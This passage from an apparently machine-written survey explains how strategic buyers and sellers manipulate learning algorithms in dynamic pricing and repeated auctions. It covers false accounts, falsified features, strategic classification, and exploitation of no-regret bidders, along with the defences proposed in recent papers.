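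A seller who sees the bids can still choose not to learn from their size. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) uses auction outcomes instead of bid levels to estimate what bidders want. The lies that lost the bidder nothing in the sealed-bid example, such as bidding exactly the current price, then have no effect, because the algorithm records only who won, and these lies don't change that. To change the record, the bidder has to lose an auction it would have liked to win or win one it would rather have lost, so every lie that influences prices leaves it worse off in that auction.

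Kanoria and Nazerzadeh contrast this approach with their own extension to contexts. Golrezaei and colleagues assume impatient bidders, so the seller can use a bidder's own history to set that bidder's reserve, and they let the distribution of the random part of valuations change over time. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh keep that distribution fixed but allow patient bidders, so they estimate the effect of the context from the other bidders' bids alone. They then lower each reserve slightly in case an error in the estimate would otherwise price a bidder out.

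### Few bidders, false accounts and collusion

Setting each bidder's reserve from the other bidders' bids works best when bidders are alike. If one bidder's valuations lie between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0.1 and 1.1, the method sets the reserves the wrong way round, at 0.5 for the stronger bidder and 0.55 for the weaker one. The seller earns only 0.54% less than in the best auction, because both reserves are still close to their best levels. If the ranges differ by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the loss is 3.9%. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that the loss grows with the square of the difference.

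The method fails when one bidder is dominant. Suppose one bidder always values the item at 0.9 and the other's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The strong bidder faces a reserve of 0.1 and pays the higher of that reserve and the rival's bid, which averages 0.125. Nedelec and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because sellers have most to gain from choosing reserves well when bidders differ.

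Sorting bidders into groups with similar valuations would make their data better substitutes for each other, but each group would have fewer bidders. Each member's bids would then have more influence on its rivals' reserves, and a few members could control the group's data. Pooling data from many kinds of items reduces the influence of each bid, but the resulting reserve fits no item well.

Preventing a bidder's bids from affecting its own reserve also requires the seller to know which accounts belong to the same bidder. In the earlier example of two bidders with valuations between 0 and 1, one of them could open a second account that bids 0.135 in every auction. Half of the data for each real bidder's reserve would then consist of bids of 0.135. Charging 0.135 would appear to earn 0.126 per bid, slightly more than the 0.125 from charging 0.5, so both reserves would fall to 0.135. The false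 account would never win, because its own reserve is set from the two real bidders' honest bids and would stay at 0.5. Its owner would therefore pay nothing for the false bids and would almost double its surplus.

Two bidders can achieve something similar by agreement. If each bids 0.4 whenever its valuation is between 0.4 and just over 0.6, each lowers the other's reserve to 0.4.

| Behaviour | Real bidders' reserve | Revenue per round | Surplus of each real bidder |
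|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Both shade by agreement | 0.4 | 0.389 | 0.117 |
| One opens a false account | 0.135 | 0.348 | 0.158 |
| Both honest, no reserve | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The agreement is less stable than the false account. Each bidder would gain by returning to honest bidding while its partner continues to shade, because its own reserve depends only on the partner's bids. But bidders who meet in very many auctions can punish a partner who does this. Partners could also agree to bid almost nothing all the time, which would bring both reserves close to zero. With a fixed reserve of 0.5, the seller would still earn 0.5 on every sale.

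The Sparse Update Mechanism is less vulnerable to false accounts and collusion. Its seller never uses the buyer's identity, and the proof allows any division of the rounds among buyers. Several accounts with one owner, or several buyers who share their surplus and information, therefore count as one buyer who comes more often. The limit on the gain from a lie stays the same because it depends on the discount factor, not the number of visits. But in Huang and colleagues' large market, the limit depends on how often a bidder comes, so a bidder with ten accounts can have ten times as much to gain as the seller has allowed for.

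Most of these defences need conditions that advertising exchanges lack. Few intermediaries bid there, they differ from each other, and they are no less patient than the seller, so Nedelec and colleagues conclude that none of the mechanisms they review can enforce honest bidding. The sparse mechanism needs impatient buyers. If the buyer were the intermediary described earlier, with a million rounds a day and a horizon of nearly 100 million, then under the formula for ρ with ε = 0.1 the seller would learn from about one bid in 200 trillion, or one every half a million years.

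## Buyers who falsify their features

The buyers described so far influence prices through their purchases or bids, so they profit from lying only if they will buy again. A seller that personalises prices also uses data about each buyer, such as income, location or type of phone. A buyer who alters that data can get a lower price even on a single purchase. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Home Depot, whose website charged Android users more. Buyers can avoid the higher price with a browser plugin that disguises their device. Borrowers misstate their income to get a cheaper loan, and drivers understate their mileage to get cheaper insurance.

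### What a false report gains and wastes

Suppose a buyer's valuation is some feature x plus a random amount spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. At a price of p the buyer accepts with probability 0.5 + x − p, so expected revenue is p·(0.5 + x − p), and the best price is

p = 0.25 + 0.5x.

The price therefore rises by 0.5 per unit of the feature. The buyer reports its own x and can shift the report by Δ at a cost of Δ², in effort or forged documents. It chooses Δ = −0.25, which minimises 0.5Δ + Δ². This lowers the price by 0.125 and costs 0.0625 in falsification, for a net gain of 0.0625.

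If x is 1, the price falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and the seller's expected revenue falls from 0.5625 to about 0.547. The loss is small because revenue is nearly flat around the best price. In this example, a price that is wrong by e lowers expected revenue by e². But a seller that believes the reports loses this amount on every buyer, however much data it collects.

The seller can respond by adding 0.125 to every price. Buyers still lower their reports by 0.25, because the addition leaves the slope at 0.5 and the most profitable shift depends only on the slope. A buyer who reported honestly would now pay 0.875. Buyers who lower their reports pay the same price as if nobody could falsify their features, but each wastes 0.0625 on falsifying.

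A flatter price would reduce the waste. With a slope of 0.25, buyers shift their reports by only 0.125 and spend about 0.016 doing so. If the feature is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the flatter price reduces the seller's revenue by about 0.0013 per buyer and saves each buyer 0.047 in falsification costs. But the seller has no reason to flatten the price, because it would bear the whole loss while buyers kept the saving.

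### Learning from prices that ignore the data

In practice the seller has to learn how features affect valuations. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a new buyer with d features arrives in each round. The buyer's valuation is a weighted sum of the true features plus noise, but the seller sees only the reported features and whether the buyer accepts the price. Buyers falsify their data but are myopic in their purchases. Regret is the revenue lost relative to a seller who knows the weights and every buyer's true features and sets the best price for each buyer.

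If the seller learns the weights but trusts the reports, regret grows in proportion to T, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such a seller is "not better than a random pricing policy". That is true only of the growth rate. In the example with x = 1, random prices between 0 and 1.5 would lose about 0.20 per buyer, while trusting the reports would lose 0.016.

Their solution starts with rounds in which the seller draws prices at random and tells buyers that it is doing so. Since the price does not depend on the report, buyers have no reason to falsify, and the seller can estimate the weights from true features. In the remaining rounds it uses the reports but corrects for the expected shift. Write u for the expected valuation that the report implies, g(u) for the best price at that valuation, g′(u) for the slope of g, β for the list of weights and A for a matrix of falsification costs. Changing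 the features by a list of amounts Δ costs the buyer ½ΔᵀAΔ. The seller then posts

g(u + βᵀA⁻¹β · g′(u)),

with its estimates in place of u and β. In the example β is 1, A is 2 and g′ is 0.5, so the seller adds 0.25 to the reported feature and 0.125 to the price.

The seller works in episodes that double in length and explores for about √ℓ rounds in an episode of ℓ rounds, which adds about √ℓ to regret. In the remaining rounds, the squared error in prices is about 1/√ℓ. Since the loss in each round depends on this squared error, these rounds also add about √ℓ. Total regret is O(√(dT)), and no policy's regret can grow more slowly in T than √T.

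The buyers in this model expect to pay g(u) and do not account for the correction. In the example this makes no difference, because the correction is the same for everyone. When g is curved, the correction varies with the report and changes the slope, so a buyer who knew about it would shift by a different amount than the seller assumes.

If the seller does not know the falsification costs, it can learn from buyers who return. Suppose a buyer reported 1 in an exploration round and reports 0.75 when the price depends on the feature. The seller matches the two visits by an email address or social security number and sees a shift of −0.25. It needs to estimate only one number per feature this way, or 10 numbers for 10 features, whereas the full cost matrix would have 55. Let τ be the share of buyers who purchase in both kinds of round. Regret is then

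O(√(dT) + d√T/τ).

With four features and τ = 0.1%, the second term is 2,000 times the first if the constants are equal, so the guarantee is weak when few buyers return.

Matching visits also undermines the assumption that buyers are honest during exploration. The seller stores a buyer's true features and uses them to price later purchases, so a buyer who expects to return has a reason to lie from the start, as in the repeated pricing game. A buyer who knew that the seller already had its true features would not bother to falsify them later. The matched pair would then show no shift, and the seller would wrongly conclude that new buyers don't falsify either.

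Liu and colleagues tested the policies in simulations with two features between 0 and 4 and normally distributed noise. Falsification cost so little that, by their formulas, a buyer with average features lowers one of them from 2 to about 0.55, which cuts the price from 1.99 to 1.40 once the seller knows the weights. A seller who trusted this report would lose about an eighth of the expected revenue. Over 100 runs, regret grew faster for the seller who trusted reports than for sellers who corrected them. Regret under the correcting policies was lowest when falsification cost four times the base amount and highest when it cost a quarter of that amount. When the seller did not know the costs, raising τ from 0.05% to 0.1% lowered regret.

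Another experiment used 20 samples of 12,800 applications, drawn from 208,805 car loan applications from 2002 to 2004. The correcting policies again had lower regret. However, the records do not show how borrowers would have responded to other prices or which borrowers lied, so the experiment simulated both the responses and the lies. The four features were the loan amount, the credit score, the prime rate and a competitor's rate. The simulation let borrowers falsify all four, although the prime rate is a published benchmark that borrowers do not report.

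### Separating verified data from self-reported data

*SALE* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026) divides buyers' features into two groups. The seller can check verified features, such as repayment history, against its own records or a third party's. Buyers can falsify only the features they report themselves, so the seller corrects only for shifts in those. It uses the verified features to explore more efficiently.

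Suppose prices can range from 0 to 140, but the verified features show that a buyer's valuation must be between 40 and 60. If the seller draws a random price from the narrower range, a buyer whose valuation is 50 accepts half the time. The seller records 60 for an acceptance and 40 for a refusal, so the average record equals the valuation. With random prices from the full range, the seller would have to record 140 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. The average would still be 50, but the variance would be 4,500 instead of 100, so the seller would need 45 times as many observations for the same precision. LEAP used the same method of recording the top or bottom of the price range, with prices between 0 and 1. Prices close to the valuation also lose less revenue while the seller explores. Because the range depends only on verified features, buyers still have no reason to falsify their other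 features.

The seller calculates each range from its latest estimates and adds a margin for error. If a valuation still falls outside the range, the seller's record of it averages to the nearest end of the range rather than to the valuation, which biases the next estimate. Zou and colleagues prove that the policy very probably corrects itself after such a miss if the previous estimate was accurate enough.

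SALE also drops two simplifying assumptions. The seller need not know how the noise in valuations is distributed, and there may be very many features as long as few of them matter. It estimates the weights with a method that sets most of them to zero, then estimates the noise distribution from the same data. With known falsification costs, the worst-case regret is

Õ(ρ⁴ · [T·(1 + s₀ log(d + 1))]^((2m+3)/(4m+1))),

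where s₀ is the number of weights that are not zero, m ≥ 3 measures how smooth the noise distribution is, and ρ rises as falsification gets cheaper. The power of T is 9/13, or about 0.69, for m = 3 and approaches 1/2 as m grows. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so the seller can consider a thousand features at little extra cost. Narrower price ranges reduce the bound by a constant factor but do not change the power of T.

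The factor ρ⁴ can be very large. In both papers' simulations, the base cost matrix has a ρ of 8, so ρ⁴ is 4,096. If the seller has to learn the falsification costs from returning buyers, the bound also grows in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is defined slightly differently.

The table gives the reductions in average regret that Zou and colleagues found in simulations with 100 runs each.

| Setting | SALE compared with | Reduction in regret |
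|---|---|---|
| 20, 100 or 1,000 features, 80% of them verified | Same policy with random prices from the full range | 33–48% |
| Skewed noise, no verified features | Same policy with normal noise assumed | 49% |
| Car loans, 64 verified and 2 self-reported features | Same policy with random prices from the full range | 22.4% |
| Unknown falsification costs, half of 50 features verified | Same policy with random prices from the full range | 17.0–20.6% |

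Every policy in the right-hand comparison corrects for falsified reports. The table therefore measures the benefit of narrower price ranges and of learning the noise distribution, not the benefit of the correction. A policy that trusted the reports had the highest regret in every comparison that included one, but it also assumed normally distributed noise, so its regret reflects both errors. The simulations of Liu and colleagues, in which all sellers know the noise distribution, are better evidence that the correction helps.

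In another experiment, SALE reduced regret by 15–17% when 10 of 50 features were verified and by 31–33% when 40 were. The car-loan result is less certain because it varied a lot between runs and its two self-reported features were invented for the simulation.

With unknown costs, SALE lost 2.67 million over 204,600 buyers, or about 13 per buyer when valuations averaged 50. It had matched only about four returning buyers by the end. With about 228 matches, the loss was only slightly lower, at 2.42 million. A few matches were enough because the simulated buyers follow the formula exactly, so the seller can infer the shift almost perfectly from a single matched pair. Real buyers would vary, and the seller would need many more matches to average out the differences.

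### Rules that change the data they learn from

Falsified features are a problem for any decision rule when the people it applies to know how it works. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this problem for yes-or-no decisions, calling it strategic classification. For example, a loan applicant alters their profile if approval is worth more to them than the money and effort required. All applicants want approval, so falsification harms the lender only when it gets a bad borrower approved.

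*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) considers a lender who faces T applicants one after another and wants to do as well as the best of N possible rules. The lender knows which false profiles each applicant could adopt, but sees only the profile the applicant submits. The lender can get honest data by occasionally approving everyone, because nobody then needs to lie. Random prices that ignore a buyer's features have the same effect.

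The lender also learns the true profile of anyone it rejects, because an applicant who could have adopted an approved profile would have done so. An earlier algorithm learned only from rounds in which the lender approved everyone, and its regret grew as T^(3/4). Hutton and colleagues learn from rejections as well, which reduces regret to O(√(T log N)). For a million applicants (T) and 1,000 rules (N), the two bounds are about 67,000 and 2,600 mistakes, ignoring constants. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, even when applicants are honest.

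A lender with low regret can still lose money to falsification. Regret compares the lender with the best fixed rule when applicants lie to that rule too, so if every rule is easy to fool, the lender can have low regret and still approve many bad borrowers. Liu and colleagues use a stricter benchmark, the revenue the seller would earn if it knew buyers' true features.

The lender must also reveal which rule it has drawn before the applicant responds. If applicants know only the probabilities, regret can grow in proportion to T. The pricing policies likewise announce each exploration round in advance. Suppose the seller in the example instead explored in 10% of rounds without announcing which. Buyers would face an average slope of 0.45 and lower every report by 0.225, even in the exploration rounds. The Sparse Update Mechanism, by contrast, hides which rounds it learns from, because its buyers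 lie to influence later prices. A buyer who falsifies features wants a lower price now, so it reports truthfully only when it knows that its report won't affect that price.

Random choice has limits even when the lender reveals it. Hutton and colleagues show that if one of the rules would make no mistakes, randomising can reduce the lender's mistakes over a short period, but over a long period the number of mistakes the lender can't avoid still grows with the number of false profiles open to an applicant.

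In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the broader term "performative prediction" for cases in which using a predictive rule changes the data it predicts. A common response is to retrain the rule on the new data. Retraining works well for the seller in the example with a slope of 0.5. The seller finds that buyers who report 0.75 behave as if their valuations centred on 1, so it raises its prices by 0.125 without needing to know about the falsification. The policy that treats reports as true has linear regret because it learns from honest reports and applies the result to false ones.

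Retraining can also get stuck at a low price. Suppose two thirds of a shop's customers are students who value a product at 4, and the rest value it at 10. The shop starts with accurate records, so it charges students 4 and everyone else 10. A fake student card costs 3, which is less than the 6 it saves, so all the other customers buy one. When the shop retrains, all its customers appear to be students. If it charged them 10, only a third would buy and it would earn 3.33 per customer, so it keeps the student price at 4. Nobody pays the full price any more, so the shop gets no new data on it.

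Every further round of retraining produces the same prices, and the shop earns 4 per customer. If it cut the full price to just under 7, fake cards would no longer be worth buying, and it would earn almost 5. Retraining never finds this price because it optimizes prices for the customers now in each group, without accounting for how prices change who joins which group. In the terms of performative prediction, the shop's rule is stable but not optimal. To find the better rule, the shop has to try different full prices and see how many customers stop claiming the discount.

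### When buyers do not follow the cost model

All these corrections depend on predicting how far buyers will shift their reports. Suppose falsification in the first example actually costs 4Δ² instead of Δ². Buyers then shift by only 0.0625, which lowers the price by about 0.031. A seller who still adds 0.125 to the price overcharges everyone by about 0.094 and loses nine times as much revenue as it would by trusting the reports. In this example, correcting the price loses more revenue than trusting the reports whenever the seller assumes more than twice the true shift.

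Differences between buyers cause a similar problem. If half of buyers cannot falsify and the other half can do so at a cost of Δ²/2, the second group shifts its features by 0.5 and cuts its price by 0.25. The average cut is 0.125. Adding this to every price halves the seller's loss, but honest buyers then pay 0.125 too much and dishonest ones 0.125 too little. Liu and colleagues' method can correct each group separately if the seller knows who belongs to which, but buyers who forge documents are unlikely to reveal it. Zou and colleagues leave costs that vary between buyers or over time to future work.

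The formula also treats each buyer as certain to buy. A buyer with a 75% chance of buying gains three quarters as much from a lower price, so it should shift its report roughly three quarters as far. A buyer that is certain not to buy has no reason to falsify its features.

How much buyers lie also depends on how the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. With a quadratic cost, a small lie costs almost nothing, so everyone lies a little. Disguising a phone has a fixed cost, because the buyer either installs the plugin or doesn't. If installing it takes $5 worth of effort, the seller can charge Android users up to $5 more without giving them a reason to install it.

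In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart studied how the shape of the cost of falsifying data affects regression. A statistician fits a model to honest data, then applies it to people who falsify their features at a known cost. If shifting each feature by Δ costs Δ²/2, a person who wants a lower score shifts each feature by its weight in the model, which lowers the score by the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard method for avoiding overfitting, penalises this same sum, so shrinking the weights to avoid overfitting also reduces falsification.

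If the cost is proportional to the size of the lie, the statistician can prevent falsification completely by keeping each weight below the cost per unit. Suppose each unit of shift costs 0.4 in the pricing example. A buyer would report honestly at any slope below 0.4, but at a slope of 0.5 it would lower its report as far as it could. With features spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the flatter price would cost the seller only about 0.0002 per buyer. But the seller would have to know the cost per unit, which can fall quickly. Liu and colleagues mention websites that produce convincing payslips for a chosen job and income.

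Verification avoids some of this guesswork, but it is expensive. Zou and colleagues describe one method in which a lender telephones an applicant who claims to work in an appliance shop and asks which brands of refrigerator the shop sells. They take the set of verified features as given and suggest that later work let the seller decide which features are worth checking.

Some buyers really do change their features. A driver who drives less to get a cheaper policy has not falsified anything, and insurance may now be worth less to them. If a buyer in the example really lowers the feature by 0.25 and their valuation falls by the same amount, the best price is 0.125 lower. A seller who assumes the change is false and adds 0.125 back charges too much. The pricing models rule this out by assuming that altered features never change the valuation. In loans and insurance, features also predict the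 seller's costs. A borrower who exaggerates their income may be more likely to default, but these models include only revenue.

Verified data can still mislead a seller. Hutton and colleagues give the example of applicants who open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores. A lender can verify that the new score is accurate, but the applicant may be no more likely to repay the loan. SALE would treat such a score as fixed and would not correct for it.

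## When the buyer is the learner and the seller adapts

Buyers also use learning algorithms. In a first-price auction, a bidder gains nothing by bidding its full valuation, and the best lower bid depends on floors and rival bids that it can't see in advance. Advertisers who enter millions of auctions therefore leave the bidding to software that learns from past results. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) cite a study of Bing in which most bidders behaved much as no-regret algorithms would. They ask how much a seller can earn from such a buyer.

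The buyer in the model draws a new valuation each round from a fixed distribution and runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each possible valuation. In each round the seller sets the allocation and payment for every possible bid, and it may never charge more than the bid. The buyer's hindsight regret is the surplus it lost relative to the best fixed bid for each valuation.

### Free goods first, high prices later

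Many standard algorithms favour whatever has done best on average so far. Let σ_i be the total surplus that bid i would have earned up to now. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever

σ_i < σ_j − γT

for some other bid j, it chooses bid i with probability at most γ. Here γ is a small number that shrinks to zero as T grows, not the discount factor. Common versions of EXP3 are mean-based, and so is multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each option exponentially with its past earnings.

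A seller can exploit this by building up a good record for a bid and then raising its price. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the buyer's valuation is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer can bid 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which always wins. Over 1,200 rounds, the seller charges nothing for the first 600 and 1 per round for the rest. The table shows the running total for a bid of 1, calculated as if the buyer had the same valuation in every round.

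| Valuation | Total after 600 free rounds | Change per round at a price of 1 | Last round in which the buyer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −0.75 | 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −0.5 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |

The buyer pays 1 in every round from 601 to 800, which earns the seller 200. It pays 1 in half of the last 400 rounds, which earns another 200. The seller's total is 400, whereas the best fixed price would have earned 300. Yet the buyer's hindsight regret is zero. With a valuation of 1/2, for example, it ends with no surplus, and bidding 0 or 1 throughout would also have left it with none.

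To collect almost the whole valuation, the seller offers a series of options, all for a bid of 1. Each option gives the buyer nothing at first, then the unit for free, then the unit at a price of 1 until the game ends. Each option's free period starts when the previous option's ends. For example, in a game of 10,000 rounds, the first free period could last 1,000 rounds and each later one could be 10% shorter than the one before.

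A buyer with a valuation of 0.5 builds up a total of 500 on the first option. When that option starts to cost 1, its total falls by 0.5 per round, while the total for the second option, now free, rises by 0.5 per round. The two totals are equal after 500 rounds. Until then, the buyer keeps paying 1 for a unit it could have had for free. It then switches to the second option for the remaining 400 free rounds, and the same thing happens with the third.

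The gap between the two totals closes by 1 per round whatever the valuation is, so after a free period of L rounds, a buyer with valuation v pays a price of 1 in each of v·L rounds. The total is what the free units were worth to it. With 22 options the free periods cover 90% of the game, so for valuations up to 0.9 the seller collects about 90% of what all the units are worth to the buyer. More options and shorter periods bring this close to 100%. The seller doesn't need to know the distribution of valuations or which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends full extraction to several mean-based buyers with the same distribution of valuations.

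These schemes are nothing like a normal auction, and they work only if the buyer considers bidding above its valuation, which it has no reason to do in a first-price auction. Braverman and colleagues show that a seller can still profit from a mean-based buyer who never overbids, by starting with a high reserve and lowering it. In the 1,200-round example, suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400. When the buyer's valuation is 1, the higher bid earns it 0.5 per round. The lower bid earns 0.75 per round but starts winning 400 rounds late, so its total catches up only in the last round. The buyer therefore pays 1/2 throughout when its valuation is 1, and the seller's total revenue in the example is 350. For some distributions of valuations, falling reserves can earn any desired multiple of the revenue from the best fixed price, though still only a small fraction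 of the buyer's total valuation.

### Swap regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same weakness in general games with no private information. It compares the exploiter's payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most the exploiter could get by openly committing to a strategy. Against any no-regret learner, the exploiter can get at least nearly this much by playing the same strategy every round, because the learner eventually finds the best response. The paper examines whether the exploiter can get more by varying its play.

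In one of their games, the leader chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and 0.1 replaces a small number in the original.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. A mean-based learner soon settles on Left, whose total payoff reaches 50 while Middle's falls to −500. Once the leader switches, Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but Middle's earlier losses keep its total below zero until round 1,000. The leader collects 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, or about 900.

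The learner finishes with a payoff of about 0, and no single column would have earned more over the whole game. Its mistake shows up only in the rounds in which it chose Right, where Middle would have earned 450 more. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. If i_t is the learner's action in round t and r_t(i) is what action i would have earned, then

swap regret = max_π Σ_t [r_t(π(i_t)) − r_t(i_t)],

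where π is any rule that replaces every use of one action with another, such as "Middle whenever I chose Right". Hindsight regret allows only rules that replace everything with the same action.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the leader's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. Across the rounds where the learner takes a given action, the leader's moves average out to some mixed strategy, and with almost no swap regret the learner's action is close to a best response to that strategy. The leader could have had the same result by openly committing to the strategy, so it earns at most about the Stackelberg value in those rounds. If the learner has only two actions, any no-regret algorithm is safe, because it also has no swap regret.

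Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to prevent a leader from exploiting a learning algorithm. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any sequence of payoffs on which an algorithm has high swap regret into a game in which a leader exploits the algorithm.

However, it can be a long time before this protection takes effect. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a game in which the wrong action lowers the learner's payoff by only ε but raises the leader's by 1. If ε is 0.01, a learner with swap regret of 0.005 per round can give the leader 0.5 per round above the Stackelberg value.

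The guarantee also covers only one learner. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each try to match an opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent wants them to disagree. Even when both learners run a standard no-swap-regret algorithm, the opponent can manipulate them jointly. With budgets, an algorithm may also react too slowly when the other side's best plan changes over time. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) therefore calls an algorithm manipulable only if the opponent can do better than it could by committing to a strategy within its own budget.

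### Why private valuations need more

The pricing example with free goods has only two bids, so each copy of the buyer's algorithm has no swap regret. The seller still earned 400 instead of 300. The result for two actions does not apply because the buyer's full strategy assigns a bid to every valuation, and the separate copies never compare their behaviour.

With a valuation of 1/4, the buyer stopped buying after round 800. If it had done the same with a valuation of 1/2, its running total for that valuation would have been 200 instead of zero. Braverman and colleagues base their defence on this comparison. For each valuation, their algorithm can choose a fixed bid or an extra option, which is to bid as it would with a lower valuation. In the example, a buyer using the extra option also stops buying after round 800 with a valuation of 1/2, and revenue falls to 300.

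In the long run, such a buyer does not regret passing up the chance to act as it would have with a lower valuation. The average quantities and payments for each valuation therefore form a nearly incentive-compatible mechanism for a single sale. By Myerson's theorem, the seller can then earn at most the revenue of the best posted price, plus a term of order T^(3/4), over the whole game.

Other Bayesian games (games with private information) require stronger versions of swap regret, which consider changes to the whole rule that maps private information to actions. The first general algorithm for this, from 2022, takes exponential time, but a 2025 algorithm by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is efficient. Auctions have a structure that allows something simpler.

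### Turning a standard algorithm into a robust bidder

In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) study one buyer in repeated first-price auctions. They call a bidding algorithm strategically robust if the seller cannot keep average revenue above what the best posted price would earn. They prove that the seller can exploit the buyer even when the buyer's hindsight regret is negative, meaning the buyer did better than any fixed bidding rule would have.

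For example, suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best posted price earns 250 over 1,000 rounds. For the first 500 rounds the lowest winning bid is 0.6, and the buyer bids 0.6 whenever its valuation is above 0.4. For the next 500 the lowest winning bid is 0.3, and the buyer bids 0.3 whenever its valuation is above 0.3. The seller earns 285. The buyer's surplus is 152.5, while the best fixed rule for turning valuations into bids would have earned it only 125, because no fixed rule could adjust when the price fell.

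The buyer's error is to buy at 0.6 with a valuation between 0.4 and 0.6. Its gains at higher valuations hide the loss. A robust algorithm looks at the lowest valuation at which it still buys. Let h be the price, w that lowest valuation, and q the probability that the valuation is at least w. The seller's revenue in the round can be split as

q·h = q·w + q·(h − w).

The first term is what a truthful buyer would pay on average at a posted price of w, so it is at most the revenue of the best posted price. The second term can be positive only when the buyer overpays at the margin. In the first 500 rounds of the example, the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.12, which gives the revenue of 0.36 per round.

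The second term is also the buyer's linearised regret for not having bid zero. Linearised regret replaces each round's surplus with a straight-line approximation around the strategy the buyer used. Many learning algorithms already keep this regret low, so Cai, Luo and colleagues adapt the buyer's problem to suit them. They describe the buyer's strategy by the probability of each bid, compute how surplus changes with each probability, and pass those slopes to a standard algorithm as if they were payoffs. The seller could otherwise exploit multiplicative weights, but this change makes it robust. With K possible bids, both its regret and the seller's excess revenue are of order √(T log K). For a million rounds and 100 bids, that is about 2,100, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for an earlier method of order √(TK).

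A buyer that does not know the distribution of its own valuations can estimate it from past rounds. The estimate has to err on the low side. The proof caps the seller's revenue at what the best posted price would earn under the estimated distribution, so an estimate that is too high would let the seller earn more than the best posted price would under the true distribution.

*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) independently found the same conversion and extended it to several bidders. The seller may change the auction format every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. The schemes with free periods meet both conditions. If all bidders use the conversion, the seller earns at most the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction plus a term that grows as √T. Zhao's bidders know their own distributions,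 and after each round they learn what every bid would have won and cost. An advertiser doesn't get this feedback if its exchange reveals only whether it won and what it paid.

### Smaller gains and hard calculations

The large gains from exploiting a learner require the two sides' interests to be partly aligned. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a no-regret learner limits its opponent's average payoff to the value of the game. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) measures how much an opponent can still extract in total from a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. This total depends on the step size η, which sets how strongly the learner reacts to each payoff.

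If the learner's step size η is small, it is slow to abandon bad actions, and an opponent can profit without changing its play, by an amount proportional to 1/η for each bad action. If η is large, the learner overreacts, and in most randomly drawn games an opponent can gain on the order of ηT over T rounds by alternating between strategies. The learner does best with η around 1/√T, which keeps both gains near √T. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, whereas a gain of 1/12 per round, as in the pricing example, would exceed 83,000.

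The best plan for exploiting a learner can also be hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a small constant of the best possible against a mean-based learner. The result covers general games in which the number of actions grows with T. In zero-sum games, near-optimal plans are easy to compute. The result gives buyers little protection, because a seller needs only a profitable plan, and the one by Braverman and colleagues can be written in a few lines.

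### A valuation that never changes

The caps on revenue assume that the buyer draws a new valuation each round, so the seller learns nothing about the current valuation from past bids. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) returns to a buyer with one fixed valuation and proves that every no-regret algorithm, including those with no swap regret, lets the seller take almost all the surplus.

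The seller uses the same plan that strategic buyers defeat in the rest of the literature. Suppose the buyer's valuation is either 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. The seller posts 0.35 until the buyer's algorithm has visibly learned to accept or refuse, then posts a price just below the valuation it has inferred. A buyer with a valuation of 0.4 would have kept 0.1 per round under the best fixed price of 0.3, but now keeps almost nothing. Its swap regret is still low because accepting was the right response to each price. It lost its surplus because those acceptances revealed its valuation. A no-regret buyer thus behaves much like the myopic buyer against whom ordinary price-learning algorithms work well.

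In Okumura's defence, the buyer tests whether the seller's pricing policy is stable. The buyer first explores in a way that does not depend on its valuation, which gives it a baseline. It then learns normally while comparing new results with the baseline, and stops buying for good if the results suggest that the seller is adapting to it. The seller's best response to this threat is to keep its policy stable. In the long run each buyer gets at least what it would have had under the seller's best fixed menu. But the buyer must be ready to give up profitable purchases for ever, which is as hard to make credible as a seller's threat to end all trade.

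### Where the symmetry with the seller's problem fails

Learning sellers and learning buyers are exploited in the same way. Each judges its algorithm by hindsight regret, and the other side acts to make a bad outcome look like the best available. Examples are the buyer who accepts nothing above 0.2 and the seller who gives away 600 units.

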